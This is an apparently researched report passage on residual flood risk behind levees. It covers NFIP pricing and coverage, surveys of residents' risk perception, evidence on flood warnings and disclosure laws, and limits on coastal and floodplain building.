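Vinnakota and Ziff cite the National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) for the argument that levees leave some risk behind and so need to be combined with other measures, such as insurance. The old insurance pricing reflected that risk badly, because an owner in Zone X with a good claims history could buy a cheap "preferred risk" policy. A house behind a levee that has held for forty years is likely to have an excellent claims history, no matter how much damage a breach would do to it.

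In 2021 FEMA began introducing Risk Rating 2.0, which sets each property's premium individually, taking account of its distance from a levee and the risk that remains behind one. In principle, a house on Ferrybank's lowest street should now cost several times as much to insure as one on the slope, even though both are outside the line. Accreditation should affect premiums less than it did. Vinnakota and Ziff left the new method out of their analysis, so their findings on price describe the older system.

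The new prices are taking effect slowly because Congress limits increases to 18% a year for a main home and 25% for other policies. If a Ferrybank family pays $300 a year and its full price is $1,000, it will take eight annual increases to reach it. GAO estimates that 95% of policies may not reach their full price until 2037, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). About two-thirds of premiums rose in the first year.

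The requirement to buy flood insurance still depends on the old flood-map boundary. GAO has suggested that Congress require FEMA to study whether better information on flood risk should determine who has to buy insurance, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. A family behind an accredited levee may therefore receive a quote that reflects the risk of a breach, but it is not required to ask for one, and a family that has already dropped its insurance may never see the new price.

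Higher prices also deter some buyers. If the response that Bradt and colleagues measured holds for large price changes, doubling a premium would reduce the number of buyers by about a fifth. More accurate prices could therefore increase the number of uninsured people behind levees, at least where the old prices were too low.

### Coverage and the law in 2026

The federal programme had 4.55 million policies in 2026, down from more than 5 million a few years earlier. Private insurers had another 643,467 in May. FEMA estimates that about 4% of homeowners have flood insurance. ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it* (2026) links the decline in federal policies to rising prices, although some customers may have moved to private insurers.

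In October 2026, GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* reported that 86% of high-risk properties had no flood insurance. A 2019 estimate found that almost half of households in the Special Flood Hazard Area were insured, but the two figures probably cover different areas. Bradt and colleagues cite modelling in which the true 100-year floodplain contains 2.6 to 3.1 times as many households as FEMA's maps show. If 48% of the mapped households and 2% of the unmapped ones have insurance, then 80% to 83% of all households in the floodplain do not, which is fairly close to GAO's figure. Most of the uninsured households would then be ones the insurance mandate does not cover. Walton (2026), in *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*, reports that GAO wants Congress to require insurance for more at-risk homes, which fits this explanation.

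In May 2026 the FEMA Review Council, which a presidential order created in 2025, recommended moving some federal flood insurance policies to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service warns that private companies could take the safer properties and leave the federal programme with the riskiest ones. Several public commenters pointed out that the council had not proposed any way to get more homes insured.

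Congress has meanwhile kept the programme going through short extensions. The programme's authority expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it retroactively that November. Consumer Finance Monitor's *NFIP reauthorization included in spending bill* (2025) counted this as the 34th such extension. The current one runs until 11 December 2026, according to NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026). If it lapses, existing policies remain valid until their one-year terms end, but FEMA cannot sell new ones. The programme's Treasury borrowing limit also drops from over $30 billion to $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Congressional Research Service details potential impacts of National Flood Insurance Program lapse* (2025). The lower limit matters especially for levees, because a breach can flood thousands of insured houses on the same day.

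## Surveys of people living behind flood defences

Insurance records show that some households drop their cover once a levee is built, but not why. Researchers can ask them in a survey, although the answers depend on how the questions are worded and who replies.

### A subdivision below sea level in Stockton

*Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees* (Ludy and Kondolf, 2012) reports a survey of residents of Spanos Park West, a subdivision in Stockton, California, carried out four years after Hurricane Katrina. Developers built the subdivision between 2000 and 2004 on land that slopes from just above sea level to 1.6 metres below it. A levee accredited against the 100-year flood keeps out Bear Creek, so the subdivision is officially outside the floodplain. Ludy and Kondolf chose it partly because residents seemed as likely as anyone to know their risk. About three-quarters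 of those who replied had a university degree.

Ten of the 500 homes picked at random were empty or in foreclosure. Of the other 490 households, 114 sent back usable answers, and 65% of those respondents rated their risk of flooding as low or none. Only three could define the 100-year flood. The most common mistake was to think that such a flood comes once every hundred years. Only 12% recalled discussing flooding with an estate agent. Two had asked their agent whether they were in a floodplain, and the agents had said no.

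That answer was officially correct, and some residents drew conclusions from it. One wrote that they were "not considered to be in a floodplain because the levees have been improved". Another wrote, "We are in a FEMA Zone-X," and added that levees protected them. Both were right about the map, but it shows only that the levee should hold back the 100-year flood. They seem to have taken it as a reason not to expect any flood. A respondent who worked in planning pointed out that nobody could have got a building permit there without certified levees, so the presence of houses could look like an official assurance. California now sends a yearly notice to homes behind state and federal levees, but buyers receive it only after the purchase.

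Ludy and Kondolf's figures do not fully support their conclusion that residents believed the levee protected them from all flooding. Only 6% said they had no risk, 35% called their risk medium or high, and 39% were confident or very confident in the levee. The National Research Council nevertheless cited the survey as evidence of "considerable trust" in flood control structures. When asked how deep the water would be at their home if the levee broke during a 100-year flood, 46% answered correctly, while 47% guessed too low or did not know.

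The answer "low" is not clearly wrong either, because the survey's categories had no numbers attached. Most people would call a 1% chance of flooding each year low, but not the 26% chance it adds up to over a 30-year mortgage. The comparison with fire is better evidence that residents underestimated floods. Most respondents thought a flood about as likely as a fire, but Ludy and Kondolf put the 30-year chance of a house fire at only 4%. Residents may instead have overestimated the chance of a fire.

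The insurance figure is also evidence against general complacency. One in five respondents had a flood policy, compared with the national average of 1% that Ludy and Kondolf cite for land outside the mapped floodplain. Only 23% of households responded, and Ludy and Kondolf did not check whether the rest were different. People who worry about floods may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. But even if none of the 376 households that did not reply had a policy, nearly 5% of all the households surveyed would be insured. The 1% is a low benchmark, however, because it includes houses on hills. Take-up inside the Special Flood Hazard Area is much higher than one in five.

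The survey has no comparison group and no earlier round, so it cannot show that the levee made anyone less concerned. None of the respondents had ever been flooded at home, and people without that experience tend to feel less threatened wherever they live.

### Trust, worry and preparation

Houston, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Hazard Maps and Trust of Flood Controls*, found that residents of Newport Beach, on the Californian coast, who felt more secure because of seawalls and other flood controls dreaded floods less and worried less about the damage a major one would do. The questions partly guarantee this result, since feeling secure is close to the opposite of dread. These residents also rated their own knowledge of where floods could occur more highly, but only after the researchers had shown them a flood map.

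Houston and colleagues suspect that some of these residents have a false sense of security. This is plausible, because the oldest seawalls date from the 1920s and 1930s and are not certified against a 100-year flood, and storm surges have occasionally topped the area's walls. But the survey did not compare anyone's beliefs with the actual risk, and its sample of 201 people was not random.

*Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) compared people's beliefs about their protection with their preparation for floods in a Tasmanian city whose levees should hold until about a 200-year flood. Of the 540 residents and businesses that replied, 15% knew the level of protection and 63% thought it was higher, including 8% who thought the levees would stop every flood. If false security reduced preparation, those who overestimated the protection should have been less likely to have insurance or a written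 flood plan, but the survey found no significant relationship with either. The insurance question was a weak test, since 27% of respondents did not know whether they had flood cover, and only 11% had a written flood plan.

Surveys in Lismore, New South Wales, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The town-centre levee, finished in 2005, keeps out floods only up to the 10-year level. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* reports that 97% of 73 businesses surveyed in 2002 had a flood plan, compared with 80% of 50 businesses surveyed in late 2016 and early 2017. Chance would not easily explain a drop this large. However, the first survey came a year after a flood in the town centre and the second more than fifteen years after it, so memories of the flood may have faded for reasons unrelated to the levee.

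In the later Lismore survey, 32% of businesses thought that the levee protected them better than it did, and 34% thought that preparing was less important than before. The 34% may have been right, since the levee had made floods less frequent. Most businesses had no flood insurance, but they said that it was too expensive or that they could not get it. In March 2017, weeks after the last interviews, the river topped the levee for the first time. Of 15 businesses interviewed after the flood, 14 thought that preparedness had declined since the levee was new, though the flood may have made them judge the town's earlier preparations more harshly.

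A much larger sample from Austria agrees with the Launceston result. Carr, Seebauer and Lun (2024), in *Exploring public and private flood adaptation with an empirically grounded socio-hydrological model*, pooled surveys of 3,770 households in flood-prone municipalities. People who relied more on public flood protection felt less threatened, but this reliance had no discernible link with whether a household had taken its own measures, such as buying insurance, making an emergency plan or fitting barriers to its doors.

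Yet TU Wien's *The Two Sides of Flood Protection*, which announced the published version of the study, states that public protection reduces individual preparedness. This could be true without contradicting the survey. In Carr and colleagues' model, households prepare after they suffer flood damage and let their preparations lapse in years without floods. Defences that prevent floods therefore leave people less prepared, even if nobody trusts the defences too much. The survey gives some support to the idea that damage leads households to prepare, since those that had prepared also reported more damage from past floods.

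A one-time survey can also miss a link between worry and preparation. A worried family that moves its electrical system upstairs may then stop worrying, so the survey records it as unworried and prepared.

### Dutch households and the government's task

*Households' Perceived Responsibilities in Flood Risk Management in The Netherlands* (Terpstra and Gutteling, 2008) reports a survey of 658 Dutch people. Most saw little risk of flooding, and 73% held the government primarily responsible for protection against flood damage. Holding the government responsible is not careless in itself, because no household can build a dike. About half of the respondents saw preparing for a disaster as a responsibility they shared equally with the government, so at least a fifth must have held both views about responsibility.

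More recent Dutch surveys show that concern can change quickly. *It's not just risk—it's responsibility* (Sirenko and Filatova, 2026) compares the answers of 1,251 people in 2020 with those of 420 different people in 2023. The share who were not at all worried about flooding at home rose from 41% to 57%, even though a major flood had hit another part of the country in 2021. On average, the share planning a given protective measure, such as a pump or a water barrier, fell from 25% to 14%. Dikes cannot have improved enough in three years to justify these changes.

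Sirenko and Filatova also report a marked shift of responsibility towards the government, but this may be due to a change in the survey questions. In 2020, respondents chose from five options, with equal responsibility in the middle. In 2023, they divided 100 points among eight groups, including citizens, businesses and water authorities. Anyone who gave public bodies between 51 and 99 points counted as holding the government mostly responsible, even if they had meant to split responsibility almost evenly. When Sirenko and Filatova put both years on a common scale, the government's average share was 66.6% in 2020 and 65.5% in 2023.

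Dutch respondents who worried more were more likely to plan protective measures. This held for all six measures in 2020 and four of the six in 2023. The result seems to conflict with the findings from Austria and Launceston, but it concerns plans, and only 2% to 5% of the Dutch households had taken any given measure. Worry may lead people to say they will act without leading them to do it.

### Mistaken and reasonable low concern

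People with very different beliefs can give the same answer to a question about worry. Suppose that three Ferrybank residents each say they are not worried. Each of their houses has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would cause about $100,000 of damage, so the average loss is $1,000 a year. Only the first resident has a good reason to be calm, because they know these figures and have insured the house. The second thinks that the levee cannot fail, which puts the average loss at zero. The third accepts the 1% but expects a few inches of water and $12,500 of damage, which puts the average loss at $125 a year.

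Whether low concern is reasonable also depends on how much protection the levee gives. If the levees perform as designed, the chance of flooding over ten years is 65% for a shop in Lismore, about 5% for a house in Launceston and 0.1% behind a Dutch dike built to a 10,000-year standard. *Living behind the Launceston levee* cites research that found most Dutch people do not know how strong their defences are, so many of them may be right to feel safe but not know why.

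Small errors about how large a flood a strong levee can hold back may not matter much. A Launceston resident who thinks the levees hold back a 500-year flood puts the yearly chance of a flood overtopping them at 0.2% instead of 0.5%, and the right figure would probably not change their decisions. But a resident who thinks the levees stop every flood might ignore an order to leave.

A survey could separate these cases by asking respondents to estimate the chance of a flood at their home over the next 30 years, its likely depth and its likely cost. Researchers could then compare each answer with an estimate for that address, which must include the chance of a breach. The official flood map is a poor substitute for that estimate. A study led by the University of Vermont compared the risk perceptions of 953 Americans with FEMA's flood zones. By that standard, a Spanos Park West resident who sees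 little risk in living below sea level would be correct, because the house is in Zone X.

Many people find small probabilities hard to state, so a survey should also test whether their concern responds to the facts. Researchers could tell a random half of the respondents the estimated figures for their address, then ask everyone how worried they are and whether they would buy insurance. If the informed half is much more worried, low concern in the other half probably depends on a mistake about the risk. If the informed half is just as calm, and can repeat the figures and believes them, the other half's low concern probably does not depend on a mistake. Researchers could also put the same questions to people behind weak and strong levees. If people behind a 10-year levee are as calm as people behind a 200-year one, some of them are probably mistaken about their risk.

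Some precautions make sense even for people who are right to think a flood unlikely. A flood in Stockton would probably come in winter, and Ludy and Kondolf warn that people would survive less than an hour in water that cold. Only 13% of their respondents had prepared for a flood, for example by discussing evacuation routes or storing valuables upstairs. Learning a route takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even for a 1% yearly risk. Surveys should therefore include separate questions about whether people know a route and whether they worry about floods.

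## Whether flood warnings change what people do

Every year California writes to people who own land behind certain levees to warn them that the levees may fail. Section 9121 of the California Water Code has required this letter since 2010. The letter must say that the property is behind a levee and that levees "reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk of flooding" and can fail catastrophically. It must include the level of risk and a map if the state has them. It must also recommend flood insurance, explain how to buy it, and give the address of a website with more information, along with anything else the state's Department of Water Resources considers relevant.

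The California Department of Water Resources sends the letter, although local agencies maintain most of these levees. In 2012 the department wrote to nearly 275,000 owners in 17 counties (*DWR Notifies Central Valley Property Owners*, 2012). The levee district for St. Bernard Parish, near New Orleans, planned to model its own notice on the letter.

Owners can enter their address on a website to see whether the water could be three feet deep or more if a levee failed. The California Department of Water Resources' *Flood Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the maps behind the website do not show how often that might happen. The department also acknowledges that a better levee can increase flood risk if more building follows, but the law does not require it to say so in the letter.

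Buyers get the letter only after the sale, sometimes almost a year later, so it cannot affect their choice of house. Tenants may never see it. An owner can still buy insurance or plan an evacuation route.

There seems to be no proper evaluation of whether the letter changes what owners do. The National Research Council reported two readership surveys, in which 77% of respondents in 2010 and 85% in 2011 said the letter had raised their awareness of flood risk "a lot" or "somewhat". The share saying "a lot" fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. Only 12% in 2010 and 14% in 2011 said it had encouraged them to buy flood insurance, and some of them may never have bought any. The surveys had no comparison group, and people who answer questions about a letter are more likely than others to have read it.

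A better study could compare owners just inside the boundary of the zone where the letter is sent with similar owners just outside it. The zone creates no duty to insure, so if the owners inside bought more insurance, the letter would be the likely reason.

Sacramento has a more encouraging record. In 2004, improved levees were about to take roughly 46,000 properties off the flood map, which meant their owners would no longer be required to have flood insurance. The city's flood control agency ran a six-month campaign aimed at owners, insurance agents, lenders, officials and the media, and promoted a cheaper policy for land outside the mapped zone. According to the National Research Council, 70% of the owners kept their insurance. Some would have kept it without the campaign, however, and others may have kept it because it became cheaper or because Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in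 2005, the year the requirement ended.

### Choosing where to live

Studies of house buyers provide much stronger evidence that information about floods can change behaviour. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the property website Redfin ran on 17.5 million users in late 2020. Redfin showed randomly chosen users a flood score for every home they looked at, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme), along with the chance of a flood over 30 years. Other users saw the same listings without these figures, and neither group knew they were in an experiment. The figures came from the First Street Foundation, a non-profit that models flood risk for homes across the United States.

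Among users who had been looking at high-risk homes, those who saw the scores were looking at homes with 12% less flood risk two months later. They made offers on homes with scores about 57% lower than the homes chosen by similar users who had not seen the scores, roughly the difference between a 7 and a 3. They looked for the same price, size and number of bedrooms as before, but accepted neighbourhoods less convenient for walking and cycling. People who had been looking at safer homes hardly changed their searches. The 57% figure comes from far fewer people than the 12% figure, because Redfin could see offers only from users who hired its agents.

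The scores did not change how many people toured, made offers on or bought homes through Redfin. But a high-risk home sold for about $7,000 (1.7%) less if all the Redfin users who looked at it saw the score than if none did. Redfin had about 8% of the market, so Fairweather and colleagues estimate that prices would fall by $85,000 (21%) if every buyer had the information. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of informed buyers, which is doubtful because a risky house should attract buyers who worry less about floods as its price falls.

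This also means the same number of people may end up living in danger. If one family avoids a house by the river and another buys it at a discount, exposure has not changed. Exposure would fall only if lower prices discouraged building or left houses empty, which takes more than a few months.

Lee (2024), in *Adapting to Natural Disasters through Better Information*, examined changes over decades, during which 26 states began requiring home sellers to fill in a form about the home's known problems, including flood risk. These laws took effect between 1992 and 2003. The usual question is whether the home is in the Special Flood Hazard Area. Lee compared census blocks just inside that area with blocks just outside it, before and after each law. As in Ouazad and Kahn's boundary comparison, the danger is similar on both sides of the line, but the answer on the form differs. The duty to insure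 also changes at the line, but it predates the laws, so the before-and-after comparison largely removes its effect.

After the laws, the population of inhabited blocks just inside the line fell by 7% relative to those just outside. The share of empty homes rose from 9.5% to 10.9%. Most of the relative decline seems to have come from fewer people moving in, not from residents leaving. Lee found no such change in five other states, where the form had no question about floods.

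Lee also found that, after accounting for flood size, a community's chance of having any flood damage in a given year fell by 2.3 percentage points, which Lee reports as a 31% drop. The drop was nearly three times as large in communities with a lot of mapped floodplain as in those with little.

The 31% estimate for damage is hard to reconcile with the 7% estimate for population. If a town removed a random 7% of the houses on its floodplain, the chance that at least one of the others flooded would fall by no more than 7%. The population estimate covers only blocks within about 300 metres of the line, so the laws may have had a bigger effect on the more dangerous land further in. Buyers may also have avoided the most exposed houses within each block. If neither explains the gap, the damage estimate is probably too high.

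The disclosure laws had almost no effect on insurance. Policies per home fell by about 2% in communities with more floodplain relative to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee suggests that home buyers find it easy to choose a safer place, since they visit an average of 17 properties before they buy.

### People who already own the house

Owners cannot easily move, but they can buy flood insurance. They are much more likely to have it inside the Special Flood Hazard Area than outside it, and the reason could be the greater danger, the insurance requirement, or what owners learn from the map.

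Mulder (2021), in *Mismeasuring Risk*, tried to separate these causes by studying homes that FEMA had moved into the area when it updated its maps. Mulder used insurance records from 359 counties with new maps between 2015 and 2019. For two years, owners of newly mapped homes could still buy insurance at the lower price charged outside the area, so a price rise could not hide the effect of the new map. In those two years, insurance take-up more than doubled relative to homes in the same zip codes that stayed outside the area.

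The new map also meant that many lenders had to demand insurance. To find out how many owners would have bought it anyway, Mulder surveyed 2,167 homeowners in high-risk coastal areas. He asked those whose lender required a policy how likely they would be to buy one without the requirement. The main analysis covers 702 owners who lived within a mile of the edge of the mapped area and whose addresses Mulder could match to flood models. Owners outside the area were about 14 percentage points less likely to buy insurance voluntarily than owners inside with similar modelled risk, although premiums were 60% lower outside. Owners outside also believed they faced less danger.

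This was a survey without random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also counted people as voluntary buyers if they said they were "somewhat likely" to buy without the requirement, and some of them might not have bought. The survey is reasonable evidence that owners learn about their risk from the map, but it can't show how much of the doubling was due to information and how much to lenders.

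Some of the increase may also fade as insurance becomes more expensive. Mulder found that each 1% rise in the premium lowered the renewal rate by 0.17 percentage points. After the first two years, premiums for these homes rise by about 15% a year, which would lower the renewal rate by about 2.5 points a year.

Better information can also lead people to buy less insurance. Conell-Price and Mulder (2025), in *Does Good News Wash out the Bad*, gave homeowners an estimate of the flood risk to their own homes. Those who had thought their risk was higher than the estimate lowered their guess, but those who had thought it was lower, and so most needed a warning, barely changed theirs. Conell-Price and Mulder predict that the information would reduce voluntary insurance by more than five percentage points among owners at lower risk, though dropping insurance may be sensible for some of them.

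Fairweather and colleagues suggest that owners resist bad news about a house they already have, while buyers have no such reason to reject it. If so, the owners who get California's letter are less receptive than the buyers who saw Redfin's scores.

Messages about what other people do have not worked any better. *All by myself* reports an online game in which 1,805 homeowners in two European countries could spend money on flood protection. Some first received messages about how others had prepared, which had no detectable effect. These messages contain no information about the recipient's own house. A message from a neighbour about a real flood might have a different effect.

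### Stating the risk over 30 years

A 1% chance of flooding each year and a 26% chance over 30 years are the same risk, but people react to them differently. Researchers tested this in six online experiments with about 9,850 participants. In the first flood version, participants could pay 450 units of play money for insurance or take a 1% chance of losing 45,000, so the premium equalled the average loss. One group saw the yearly chance and another saw the chance over 30 years. One in a hundred participants, chosen at random, received real money based on their choices.

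The 30-year figure raised insurance purchases by 15 percentage points in that experiment. The increase was only 6 points among people from flood-prone counties, 72% of whom bought insurance even when they saw the yearly chance. Another experiment compared several periods:

| Stated chance of at least one flood | Increase in purchases, compared with "1% in one year" |
|---|---|
| 5% over 5 years | 14 points |
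| 10% over 10 years | 16 points |
| 26% over 30 years | 17 points |
| 87% over 200 years | 17 points |

Nobody will own a house for 200 years, so the last result suggests that the larger number sways some people without making them better informed. The longer wording also had about the same effect when insurance cost almost three times the average loss, so it can lead people to buy both good-value and poor-value insurance.

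When participants saw both the yearly and the 30-year figures, slightly fewer bought insurance than when they saw only the 30-year figure, but slightly more than when they saw only the yearly one. The researchers treat this result as tentative. It suggests that some people misread the 30-year figure as a yearly one, while others find it useful in its own right. A fair notice would give both figures, even if that makes it a little less persuasive.

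Participants learned after each round whether a flood had occurred. The effect lasted through all 15 rounds of choices, except that in the flood-prone counties it disappeared in the round right after a flood and later returned. Each round stood for a year, but participants played all 15 in one session, which gave them far less chance to forget a number than 15 years would. A trial with real insurance policies would be a much better test of whether the effect lasts.

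### Insurance after a flood

In the United States, flood insurance purchases jump after a large flood and then fade, even though the flood does not change the price of federal insurance or, as far as anyone can tell, the chance of another flood. The usual explanation, summarised for general readers by LSE (2014), is that homeowners forget past floods. Research cited in *InsurAgent* (2025), a paper that simulates insurance decisions with a language model, suggests that the increase lasts a few years.

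In California, the number of flood insurance policies reached almost half a million in 1998, a year after widespread flooding, and fell by half over the next ten years. Forgetting may not be the main reason for such declines. People who accept federal disaster aid have to buy flood insurance, and Resources' *Flood Insurance* attributes much of the jump in policies after a flood to this rule. If so, many people bought insurance because they had to, and the later decline is weaker evidence that people forget floods.

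Americans typically keep a flood policy for only two to four years, according to the National Research Council. Some drop it because they move. Still, a warning that persuades someone to buy insurance may need repeating within a few years, which is a good reason for California to send its letter every year.

### What the effective warnings had in common

The timing of a warning seems to matter most for where people live. Redfin's scores and the sellers' forms reached people before they bought a home, and both seem to have changed which homes they bought. A warning can also work after the purchase, as the new flood maps did, but those came with a demand from the lender and a temporary low price. California's letter arrives when the owner has no decision to make. House buyers make one large decision every several years, so these results are a poor guide to warnings shown to AI users, who may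 make many small decisions in a day.

A warning also needs to be about the recipient's own house. In a 2011 FEMA survey, 41% of respondents thought their community was at risk of flooding, but fewer than 23% of those thought their own home was. Redfin's scores had a large effect where they varied widely within a zip code and none where they were nearly uniform, so people seem to have used them to choose between nearby houses. But this detail alone is not enough. The homeowners in Conell-Price and Mulder's experiment also received an estimate for their own homes, and those who had underestimated their risk hardly reacted.

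There is less evidence that a warning must tell people what to do. Redfin's scores and the sellers' forms came with no advice, while California's letter recommends insurance and few readers felt encouraged to buy it. The house buyers had an easy alternative, since they could find another home of the same size and price. In Sacramento, the cheaper policy may have given people a similarly easy option. The National Research Council likewise concludes that people are more likely to protect themselves when they think a measure works and is affordable.

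These comparisons are rough because the warnings differed in several ways at once. The sellers' forms, for example, were both early and specific to the house, so Lee's results cannot show which mattered more.

### Warnings to people behind levees

The disclosure laws could mislead someone buying a house behind an accredited levee. The form usually asks whether the house is in the Special Flood Hazard Area, and the correct answer there is no. The answer to a question about past flood damage would also be no if the levee had always held. In the Stockton subdivision, such a form would have reassured buyers, as estate agents did for two residents. Flood maps can also reassure people. In one survey experiment, people who saw maps lowered their estimate of their home's flood risk over ten years by an average of 38%.

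Disclosure probably also prevented damage mostly from floods that a good levee would keep out. Lee studied only floods up to the 50-year size. A river's largest flood of the year is between the 2-year and the 10-year size in about 40% of years, but between the 40-year and the 50-year size in only 0.5%. Applying these frequencies to Lee's estimates gives the same total reduction of 2.3 percentage points, but about two-thirds of it comes from the group with the smallest floods. A levee that holds back the 100-year flood should stop every flood Lee studied, so Lee's results cannot show how much disclosure would reduce damage when a flood tops such a levee.

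Redfin's scores might work less well behind levees, too. First Street accounts for nearby flood defences, so a house behind a strong levee may get a low score even if a breach would put it under ten feet of water. Houses in a low-lying subdivision might also score so similarly that buyers could not use the scores to choose between neighbouring streets.

However, the scores had their largest effect on homes that First Street considered risky but were outside FEMA's mapped area. Fairweather and colleagues conclude that people respond when the information is new to them. Houses behind accredited levees are also outside the mapped area, and many of their owners have never heard how deep the water could get. A score that included the depth of water after a breach might therefore affect buyers there considerably.

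The evidence on whether flood maps affect insurance take-up is mixed. In Vinnakota and Ziff's small sample, take-up did not clearly fall when levee accreditation removed homes from the Special Flood Hazard Area. One would expect a large fall if take-up more than doubles when FEMA moves homes into the area.

People may also understand the remaining risk and still rely on the levee. *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria* describes one group of homeowners who understood the basic idea of residual risk but had great trust in public flood protection. A warning might do little to change their behaviour.

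California could test warnings behind levees at little cost. The law lists what the letter must cover but leaves most of the wording to the department. The department could send half of the 275,000 owners the usual letter and the other half a version with the 30-year chance of flooding and the likely depth at their address. It would first need to estimate those chances, because the zone maps do not include them. A year after sending the letters, it could compare how many owners in each half had flood insurance. If about one in five were insured, as in the Stockton survey, a trial of that size could reliably detect a difference of half a percentage point.

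## Limits on building compared with warnings

A warning leaves the choice with the buyer, so it works only if the buyer would bear the loss and has a better option, like the Redfin users who switched to a safer house of the same size and price. It affects a developer only through the price of the finished house. Warnings can lower that price. After Texas made sellers disclose in 2019 that a house was in a moderate-risk flood zone, prices in those zones fell by 4.2%, according to *The Impact of 2019 Changes to Texas' Flood Disclosure Requirements*. But a warning won't deter settlers who already know the danger and expect a levee to be built, as in Kydland and Prescott's example.

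A limit on building takes away the buyer's choice, so its effect depends on enforcement rather than on what buyers believe. The enforcer is usually a local government that gains from growth. Pinter told CapRadio that at Natomas the developers take the profits and the local tax base grows, while residents and taxpayers across the state and the country bear the long-term risk. The Napa Valley has had 28 major floods since 1862, yet from the 1970s builders put up 468 homes on at-risk land in the town of St. Helena. Most of that land is now in the mapped 100-year floodplain. Pinter (2016) reports that, according to local residents, flood risk never came up in the five-year review of the mobile home park there.

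Twelve of the 42 articles in *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* recommend stronger planning control, but that doesn't show that limits on building are effective. Some of the best evidence comes from a law that does not forbid building.

### Withdrawing federal money from the coast

In 1982 Congress mapped stretches of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and stopped most new federal spending there. The mapped areas now cover about 3.8 million acres, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Studies Examine the Effectiveness of the Coastal Barrier Resources Act*. Under the act, the government does not help pay for roads, bridges or water lines in these areas, gives no disaster aid, and sells no flood insurance for new buildings. Owners may still build at their own expense. Removing incentives is a third remedy, and it depends on builders needing the federal money and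 on nobody else replacing it.

Congress chose land with less than one building per five acres. Such land may still be empty today because it was always hard to build on, not because of the Act. Hannah Druckenmiller and four colleagues (2024) therefore looked for coastal land that Congress could just as well have chosen but did not. These control areas had similar land cover, infrastructure, flood risk and earlier development, according to Resources for the Future's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024). Gorey's *A Natural Experiment Hints at an ‘Elegant Approach’ to Climate Adaptation* (2023) reports that the government later proposed adding one of them to the system, which suggests that the match was good.

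After about forty years, the designated areas had 83% fewer buildings per acre than the controls. Neighbouring land had 37% more buildings per acre than it would have had without the Act, so some of the development had shifted there. If the neighbouring land would otherwise have been as densely built as the designated land, a neighbouring zone 2.2 times as large would be enough to hold all the houses that the Act kept out (0.83 / 0.37).

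The move still seems to have reduced flood losses. Flood insurance claims in the neighbouring areas were 40% to 64% lower per acre despite the extra buildings, or 56% to 74% lower per building. The team attributes this to the empty land acting as a buffer in storms. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the system, also reports that the Act saves the federal insurance programme $930 million a year. Part of that saving may not come from reduced damage, since the programme receives no claims from buildings it refuses to insure.

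An earlier estimate of the Act's effect is less secure. Branham, Kaza and colleagues, in *Removing federal subsidies from high-hazard coastal areas slows development*, counted buildings in aerial photographs of five states from 1980 and 2016. They compared the two sides of the Act's boundaries within 1,316 small grid squares. Land outside the boundaries gained 0.80 buildings per hectare and land inside gained 0.18, so they concluded that the Act had cut the rate of development by more than 75%.

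If the Act pushed houses across the line, as when builders moved from Millham to Ferrybank, this comparison exaggerates its effect. Applying Druckenmiller's 37% to the 2016 density outside the line would lower the estimate to about 60%, though the spillover right beside the line may differ from the average.

The two sides also differed from the start. In 1980 there were 0.50 buildings per hectare outside the boundary and 0.01 inside, and land that already has neighbours, roads and water pipes is easier to build on. Branham and colleagues tested for this by shifting the boundary up to 100 metres in either direction. The gap shrank each time, which they took as evidence that the line itself mattered, but the gap would also have shrunk if Congress had drawn the line around existing neighbourhoods. Druckenmiller's team avoided both problems by using control areas that were about as empty as the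 designated ones, so the 83% is the better estimate even though it is larger.

The Act does not work everywhere. In some states, the designated areas developed more than the control areas, and the team suspects that state and local governments replaced the federal money. Branham and colleagues describe one such case at North Topsail Beach in North Carolina, where the county supplied a water line, the state moved a highway, and a resort followed. Some land is also so attractive that owners build without help.

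The Coastal Barrier Resources Act resembles the promise that Kydland and Prescott thought a government would break. Congress has largely kept its promise, perhaps because almost nobody lived on the land to demand protection when Congress made it. The odds that a property has a seawall or similar defence are 78% lower inside the Coastal Barrier Resources System than outside. In November 2024, President Biden signed a law extending the system, according to Surfrider Foundation's *Victory for our Coasts! President Biden Signs Coastal Barrier Resources Act Expansion* (2024).

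### Building rules at the edge of the flood zone

The most common American limit is the rules for the Special Flood Hazard Area, which let people build if they raise the house. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, measured the effect of these rules in Florida. They used the first flood maps, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, because owners can later raise their land and have FEMA remove it from the flood zone. A modern map may therefore leave out houses that people built on the floodplain, which would make the rules seem to have prevented more building than they did.

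In Florida, Ostriker and Russo found 9% less development just inside the original line than just outside it. *The effects of flood zone designations on land development* (2024), a thesis on Harris County, Texas, found 64% less. Harris County may differ from Florida, but some of the gap could come from this problem with maps. The Florida figure is close to the effect of the sellers' disclosure laws, which reduced the population just inside the line by 7%. Development and population are different outcomes, but the building rules do not look much more effective than a well-timed warning at moving people off the floodplain.

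The rules had a larger effect on the houses that people built anyway. The share of new houses on raised foundations rose by 27 percentage points. Ostriker and Russo estimate, using a model of the housing market, that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of that reduction came from building in safer places and the rest from raising houses. Buyers would not pay extra for a raised house, so a warning alone would probably not have persuaded builders to raise houses.

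Raising a house adds an estimated 25% to the cost of construction. The rules are the same for every house in the flood zone, so they are too strict on land that barely qualifies and too lax in the most dangerous places. Ostriker and Russo calculate that the rules achieve at best a tenth of the possible gain. A tax equal to each house's expected flood cost would produce a much larger gain, more than $2,700 per new house.

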